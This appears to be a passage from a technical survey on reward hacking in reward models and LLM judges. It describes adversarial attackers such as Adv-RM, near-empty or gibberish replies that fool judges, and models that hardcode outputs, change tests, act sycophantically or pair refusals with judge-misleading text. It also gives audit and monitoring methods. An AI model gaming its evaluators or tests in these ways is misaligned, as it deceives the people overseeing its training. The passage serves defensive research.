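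Each part of Adv-RM's attack contributed to its success. In the synthetic setting, 92.9% of its attacks on the training prompts succeeded, meaning that the target scored the reply above average and the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Without the filter, the rate fell to 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the replies would have entered the training data without being clearly bad. Giving the two models equal weight reduced the rate to 16.4%. Removing the threshold reduced it to 0%, presumably because the attacker could then earn high rewards with replies that both models scored low.

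A dialogue evaluator whose score trains a generator is effectively a reward model, and Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack one in 2021. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* reported attacks on six more evaluators in 2022. That year, the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* cited this work and called resistance to gaming an under-researched area. The Adv-RM paper cites none of these publications, and Bukharin and colleagues believed they were the first to attack reward models adversarially. Their new contributions are attacking much larger targets and using a second model to label replies for quality.

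### Word substitution and trained attackers

The synonym-swap attack in the table is TextFooler, an older method for fooling text classifiers. It replaces individual words and keeps the versions that change the score most. In the synthetic setting, it succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the ordinary criterion and on none by the strict one. Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt by both criteria.

This comparison favours Adv-RM. TextFooler started from ordinary replies and replaced words with synonyms, which are supposed to preserve meaning, so the edited reply should be about as good as the original. It could hardly fall far enough below average to meet the strict criterion. TextFooler also had only 50 or 100 attempts per prompt (the paper gives both numbers).

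Word substitution works much better when it starts from a bad reply and has more attempts. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited replies that people had rejected to make a reward model score them above the preferred reply. At each step, a language model suggested replacement words, and the attack scored up to 256 edited versions and kept the best for the next step. With a limit of 512 steps, the attack succeeded in 99.3% of cases and took 49 steps on average, or roughly 12,000 scored versions. They warn that a smaller budget makes reward models look more robust than they are.

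Nobody checked whether the edited replies were still bad, so the labelling problem could affect this result too. Changing one number can turn a wrong answer into a right one. This probably happened in only a small share of cases, but the true success rate might be slightly lower.

The two kinds of attack also find different weaknesses. Word substitution requires a new search for every prompt and shows that a particular bad reply can score highly after a few word changes. Training an attacker takes substantial resources, but it then needs only a few attempts per prompt, and the patterns in its replies show what sort of reply the evaluator overrates in general.

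### Retraining the reward model

To defend the target, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the pairs from that attack, and trained another. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

The defence was tested by training a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the hardened reward model's scores. The chatbot kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, its best result was only slightly better than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse later. This gives developers more leeway in deciding when to stop training.

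RRM, a method that takes less compute than Adv-RM, did fairly well in the same test. It adds comparisons with random replies from other prompts, much like the negatives used to train a human-vs-random classifier. Adv-RM was more stable, but RRM achieved some of the same improvement over ordinary training without an attacker.

The overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Within this average, the score on difficult chat questions rose from 61.2 to 64.0, while ordinary chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1. The overall gain is weak evidence of better judgment, because the researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoint to keep, but it does suggest that the defence did little harm on ordinary replies.

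The whole process took 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Training a reward model takes 32 GPU-hours, and training either a chatbot or an attacker takes 192. Two rounds add two attackers and two reward models, which take another 448 GPU-hours. The 672-hour total seems to leave out the second reward model, which a developer who doesn't already have one would need to train or download.

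#### Why more adversarial pairs made results worse

Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs worsened the chatbot's final performance in the synthetic setting. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacker's replies are similar to one another. If the attacker's replies lack the same punctuation in thousands of pairs, the reward model may put too much weight on punctuation and too little on the rest of the reply.

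ATT reduced similar repetition by making its attacker fool the human-vs-random classifier too. Adv-RM subtracts its second model's score, which rewards the attacker for replies that this model scores low. This reward doesn't encourage variety, and the attacker can maximize it with one trick that works on every prompt. Adv-RM limits the effect of repetition by using few pairs, and gets some variety by collecting replies throughout the attacker's training.

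A developer could probably make use of more data by removing near-duplicates or by training several attackers against different second models. Beigi and colleagues found something similar when they stored only past attacks that their detector still missed and removed those it had learned to recognise. Increasing the store from 250 to 1,000 replies raised the average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82, but 2,000 replies gave no further gain.

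Adv-RM's pairs create another risk because they always prefer the ordinary reply to the unusual one. A reward model could fit them by scoring anything unusual low, including an answer better than those in its training data. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test Adv-RM on unusual but good replies.

### Flaws that both models share

Adv-RM won't find nonsense that both reward models overrate. If each model gives a reply a score of 2 and λ is 10, the attacker's reward is 2 − 20 = −18. The attacker therefore learns to avoid such replies, even though a chatbot trained on the target would learn to write them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

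For example, the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model for a second opinion, and the 70B model fails to detect gibberish in long texts. The attacker therefore had little incentive to try gibberish, whether or not the 340B model would have rewarded it. A separate test found that attacks on one Nemotron model failed on the other, so the 340B model probably doesn't share this flaw, but the attack alone couldn't have shown that.

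Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no clever use of the scores can solve this problem. They write the score from model j as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

where q is the reply's true quality, b_j is a constant offset for the prompt, and e_j is the model's error on this reply. Adding any amount h(x, y) to the quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, two scores of 2 could mean a quality of 2 and no errors, or a quality of −3 and a shared error of 5. Disagreement is zero either way.

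An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own mistakes look like errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent, and recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge.

The choice of second model still matters. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task from five separately pretrained language models. Reward models built on the same language model overrated each other's top-scoring replies, compared with reward models built on a different one. The two models in Adv-RM's synthetic setting differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. A developer should choose a second model with a different pretrained base and, if possible, different preference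 data.

Beigi and colleagues ran Adv-RM as a baseline on problems where shared errors are likely. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The other was code gaming, in which a model passes visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or changing the tests. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Code-gaming rate |
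|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Beigi and colleagues' method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM helped considerably, but only slightly more than averaging several reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. Adv-RM competes with their own method, so the size of their method's lead may be overstated. Their explanation is still plausible, because people often prefer replies that agree with them, and any reward model trained on such preferences could learn to favor those replies.

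### Robustness to other attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM itself to measure how well the hardened model resisted attack. ATT's training had also stopped when its own attackers kept failing, and a new attacker then broke ATT. The chatbot experiment is a more independent test, because the chatbot was rewarded for the target's score alone, with no second model involved. But the chatbot started from the same language model as the attacker, and Bukharin and colleagues did not test the retrained model with TextFooler or other standard attacks.

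Tamber and colleagues point out this gap, and their results suggest that it matters. They trained reward models against one kind of attack and tested them on others. Training against token swaps chosen with the model's own gradients reduced that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although they needed 76 steps on average instead of 49.

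Combining four kinds of adversarial training raised this to 83 steps. The attack still nearly always worked, but chatbots trained on the combined reward model were better. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred their replies 46.1% of the time and replies from chatbots with ordinary training 39.9% of the time; the rest were ties. Making a reward model's flaws harder to find can evidently improve a chatbot even if an attacker can still find them.

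Their defence makes a small random edit to a reply, such as inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalises the reward model if the edited reply scores higher than the original. Such edits very rarely improve a reply, so the defence can label the original as at least as good without a separate check. However, it covers only replies close to existing ones.

### Other ways to label an attacker's replies

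Several newer methods do not rely on a second reward model. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an evaluator to judge each step of a solution. An attacker rewrites a correct step, and a program checks the new version by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. The attacker earns 1 point for a wrong step that the evaluator accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

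As in ATT, the evaluator also trains on samples from earlier attackers. When it guided other language models through mathematics problems, their accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest competing evaluator. The evaluator still missed some mistakes, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold. The method also needs reference solutions, which open-ended conversation doesn't have.

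Another option is to control which model writes the reply. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, train a language model on a preference dataset with reversed labels, so that it tends to write bad replies. At each step, they choose one of this model's most probable next tokens that gets a high reward without being too improbable. Because the reward model guides a language model that tends to write badly, the finished reply should be bad but overrated.

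They also guide a well-behaved model towards good replies that the reward model underrates. Adding these to the training data could prevent the reward model from rejecting everything unusual. Their method was clearly better than simpler ones at finding underrated good replies, but not at finding overrated bad ones, which matter more for reward hacking.

Beigi and colleagues look inside the reward model. For each prompt, they compare its internal representations of the preferred and rejected replies, which gives a direction from worse to better. They then compute

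S = (1 − C) · G

where G measures how far the attacker's reply outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, and C measures how closely it follows the direction from worse to better. If the rejected reply scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the attacker's 4, then G is 2. With C at 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the reply may really be good. With C at 0.25, S is 1.5, and the reply becomes a bad example for the detector. During chatbot training, the detector then reduces the reward for suspicious replies. This can catch errors that a second reward model would share, but not ones that follow the direction people's preferences set, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

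Finally, an attacker can produce text that is almost certain to be bad. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a reply, and a fixed random table replaces each token with another before the reward model scores it. The result is gibberish, but the attacker can still learn which tokens lead to high scores.

Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The scrambled replies averaged −18.2 before training and 43.8 after, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5. All 800 test replies outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. Sequences of random tokens never did, so the reward model overrates only particular patterns of gibberish that take a search to find. These replies would make negative examples that don't need a second judge to confirm they are bad, but they would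 cover only gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on them to future work.

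## Auditing an evaluator before it is used as a training reward

Adversarial training finds flaws by letting a generator search for them, which takes a lot of computing time. A developer can instead estimate in advance which flaw a generator will exploit and watch for it during training. Most of the evidence comes from language-model judges that mark answers to mathematics problems. These judges usually compare an answer with a reference and return yes or no, so their mistakes are easy to identify. Dialogue evaluators often have no reference and give graded scores, and one message can have many good replies. The approach probably carries over to dialogue, but thresholds and timings measured on mathematics may not.

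### Judges that accept near-empty answers

ADEM gave high scores to a fixed phrase, and much larger language-model judges can do the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. They were training a generator to solve reasoning problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge comparing its answers to reference answers. The generator's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

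They then submitted ten near-empty responses, including stock phrases and single punctuation marks, to various judges on five sets of questions. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
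| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary in how often they accept degenerate answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted each degenerate answer on at most 1.5% of problems, while the other accepted a near-empty answer on 84.7%.

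Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better, cutting the larger model's rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. However, the equivalent fix would not suit a dialogue judge, which needs to see the conversation.

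#### The retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues got the rate close to zero by adding negative examples. They began with 160,000 labelled answers that another team had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of these examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, which typically restates the task, and labelled that sentence wrong. After checking that the new sentences didn't include any of the ten test responses, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

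The 7-billion-parameter version, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. The earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 examples alone, had rates of 1.1% and 11.5%. Ordinary training had already removed most of the problem, and the extra negatives removed most of what was left. Master-RM-7B's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the earlier judge, so the extra negatives had not made it reject everything.

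This is good evidence about one kind of flaw, but a fixed list of ten responses is a much easier test than a generator trained against the new judge. Using only the first sentence of a response as a negative example also suits mathematics better than dialogue, because the first sentence of a solution hardly ever answers the question, while a good conversational reply is often still good when cut to its first sentence.

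### Exposure

A false-positive rate describes only the judge. A flaw has no effect on training if the generator never writes anything that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore also measure how often the generator produces each pattern, and combine the two rates:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting generator's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

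Suppose that training uses 256 responses per step and the judge has two flaws:

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.5 | 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.9 | 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.15 |

The generator will probably exploit flaw A first because A earns more than twice as many rewards as B at the start, even though B would look more serious in a test of the judge alone.

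#### How the experiment worked

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, such as near-empty answers, gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct. They measured each pattern's false-positive rate by submitting an example of it as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 of the generator's responses to find how often it produced the patterns. If a pattern doesn't occur in that sample, its true share of responses is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.19.

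The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched one of these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the generator so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

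Each version then trained for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the generator, recorded which answers were actually correct. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong outputs that followed it and passed the judge had risen, as a share of all outputs, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four judges on hard and easy problems, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three used a generator whose fine-tuning included no patterns.

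#### What the runs found

The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the generator's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

The false-positive rate was more useful for predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Its AUROC was 0.937 on the 24 runs with the first four judges, not far below the 0.974 for exposure. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was misleading. One judge was 97.9% accurate but failed in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate and failed in one.

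No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, and higher exposure meant earlier exploitation. Lyu and colleagues fitted the first step of exploitation, t, to the exposure, x:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

For pattern A in the example, this gives about step 107, with a 90% range from roughly step 57 to step 200.

The researchers also tested predictions they had recorded before training. In six new runs, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner than either the false-positive rate or the frequency did. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six, and exploitation began within the predicted range. In four other runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure predicted three of the four winners. Blocking the original winner delayed exploitation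 by only 10 or 20 steps, so fixing a single flaw may gain very little time.

These results are strong, but the setting is narrow. The study used one small generator, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers already knew and had made more common. The three runs without added patterns showed no exploitation, although the generator in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had developed its stock phrases without any.

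#### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on problems the original generator had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread.

The training method explains much of this. It was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for a prompt, as ATT does, and then divides by the standard deviation. With eight responses, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets an adjusted reward of

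√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets a normalized advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted response if the judge accepts six. On hard problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the generator's usual responses. The judge accepts pattern A 50% of the time. If it accepts 20% of the usual responses on hard problems, training makes pattern A more common there. If it accepts 64% of them on easy problems, training makes pattern A less common.

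In dialogue, the equivalent of a hard prompt is probably a conversation where the evaluator gives most of the generator's ordinary replies low scores. ATT gave even human replies very low scores on some datasets, so a bad reply that it mistakenly scored high could far outscore the others.

#### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which flaw the generator exploits first, but another flaw can later replace it. This happened in three of the six two-pattern runs, where the new pattern began to rise rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. Before training, the exposure of these later patterns was only 0.89 to 1.46.

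In every run where another pattern later took over, that pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first winner. In the example, once pattern A makes up nearly all the responses, the judge accepts about half of each group. Another A response then earns no more than the average reward, while a B response still has a 90% chance of acceptance. B can take over if the generator still produces it occasionally. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the output, so the first one stayed. A developer should therefore also fix flaws that have high false-positive rates but low exposure.

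### Applying exposure to dialogue and to attackers

To apply the formula to dialogue, a developer has to decide what counts as a false positive. One option is to count the conversations in which a pattern outscores the average ordinary reply, excluding those in which people find the pattern acceptable. The exclusion is needed because a pattern such as "Me too!" is a good answer to some messages.

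The graded score is a more serious problem. A generator learning from yes-or-no verdicts gets no reward for a pattern until it produces an example the judge accepts. With a graded score, a slightly odd reply may score slightly higher, then a stranger one higher still, until the generator is writing text it would never have written at the start. The strings of asterisks and swearing that broke ATT may have developed this way. If so, their initial exposure would have been close to zero, and an audit would have missed them. Low exposure is therefore less reassuring for dialogue than for mathematics, and a trial attack is still worthwhile.

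The results also suggest how to choose attackers for adversarial training, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test this inference. An attacker can reveal only the flaws that its starting model can reach within the available training time. If a second model writes pattern A 0.1% of the time and pattern B 2% of the time, the exposures become 0.13 and 4.6, and it will probably find B first. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed only the version of the generator, a different pattern could dominate.

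ATT's attackers all started from DialoGPT, so they shared its tendencies. A developer should start attackers from several models that write differently, preferably including the model the evaluator will later train. Fine-tuning some attackers on a few examples of known tricks would also make rarer flaws easier to find.

### When reward rises and accuracy collapses

An evaluator can help training for a while and then harm it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, the current version of the same model received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of training with the correct answers.

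With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right and to repeat the answer many times. Averaging the rewards from four evaluators made the reward curve smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found tricks that worked on most of them.

Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers was more effective. Its accuracy stayed stable when it had the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and fell only slightly when it had 1%.

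Using the log-probability of "yes" as the reward may help explain why so few prompts with the correct answer were enough. Suppose an evaluator without the correct answer gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a real solution and 0.99 for an empty assurance. The assurance's reward is then 0.04 higher. With the correct answer, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.001, which makes the real solution's reward 6.9 higher. Even if only 1% of prompts include the answer, the real solution has the higher average reward, because those prompts add 0.069 to its average lead and the other 99% subtract only 0.041.

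Known answers may protect a dialogue evaluator much less than they protect a mathematical one. Gandhi and colleagues gave their judge the real human reply every time, and the model still learned to exploit the judge. A mathematical answer either matches the reference or doesn't, but a dialogue judge can give a rambling reply credit for resembling the human one. The known cases used to audit a dialogue evaluator should therefore include replies that people have already rejected and good replies that look different from the reference.

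### What to watch during training

The training judge's score alone can't reveal this kind of failure, because it rises whether or not the failure occurs. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) graded a model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for every training response.

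On medical questions, the two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues recommend watching for the two curves to move in opposite directions and ignoring the size of the gap between them. A judge that always scores 20 points too high changes the gap, but not whether either curve rises or falls. The method still assumes that the stronger judge doesn't become less accurate as the model's writing changes.

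A language model's scores from both its training judge and a stronger judge can rise while its answers become useless. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then trained language models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges gave a score directly, the models eventually did badly according to the larger judge, and using a bigger judge of this type only delayed the problem. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the models kept improving by both judges' standards. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found unjustified refusals accompanied by text that misled the judges.

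Agreement with the larger judge before training did not predict the outcome of training. Training against a direct-scoring judge with an agreement of 0.88 led to obvious reward hacking, while training against a reasoning judge with an agreement of 0.86 led to outputs that also fooled the larger judge.

#### More specific warning signs

Some evaluators grade a response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) took the criteria that the training judge said a model had newly satisfied since the last checkpoint, and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The measure responds quickly because it leaves out criteria that the model had already met.

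They also tested a signal that needs no other judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates how probable those responses are with and without it:

gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

The average is per token. A gap near zero means the model already tends to write this way without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the stronger judges' highest score, so it could help developers decide when to stop training. For dialogue, a developer could try replacing the rubric with written guidelines for good replies, but this needs testing first.

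Even accurate grading can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. In the same study, strong judges using the rubric preferred a trained model's responses, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. At least one monitoring judge should therefore evaluate responses without the training rubric.

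#### Comparing early and late replies

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, probably because it produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. The model adopted features sooner when they often appeared in good responses, because rewarding those responses also reinforced the features.

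The researchers also tested automatic monitors on the training logs. An AI agent that compared early and late outputs identified when exploitation began in all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single polite reply looks harmless, but a developer comparing step 50 with step 300 can see that every reply has become equally polite.

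### Checklist

Before training:

1. List the degenerate patterns that have fooled similar evaluators, including near-empty replies, copied context, stock phrases, gibberish and self-praise.
2. Submit each pattern in several hundred conversations and measure its false-positive rate. Have people check the accepted replies, because some may fit.
3. Sample several thousand replies from the generator that will be trained, with the prompts and temperature planned for training, and count the patterns.
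4. Calculate the exposures. Fix the highest ones first, then any pattern with a high false-positive rate.
5. Compare each pattern's scores with those of ordinary replies to the same messages, especially where ordinary replies score low.
6. Run trial attacks from several starting models, since a graded score can lead a generator to patterns that it doesn't yet produce.
7. After each fix, repeat the audit and check that the evaluator still accepts good replies, including unusual ones.

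During training:

1. Set aside conversations for monitoring, along with replies that people have already judged good or bad.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, score new replies to these conversations with the training evaluator and a stronger judge from another model family. Pause if the first score rises while the second falls.
3. Track reply length, the share of identical replies, overlap with the conversation, and the patterns from the audit. Look at the highest-scoring replies separately.
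4. Read a random sample of early and late replies side by side, even if every score is improving.
5. Save checkpoints often enough to return to one from before the scores diverged.
6. If a flaw appears, add examples of it to the evaluator's training data, retrain the evaluator and audit it again. Then resume from the earlier checkpoint, because the latest generator has already learned the trick.
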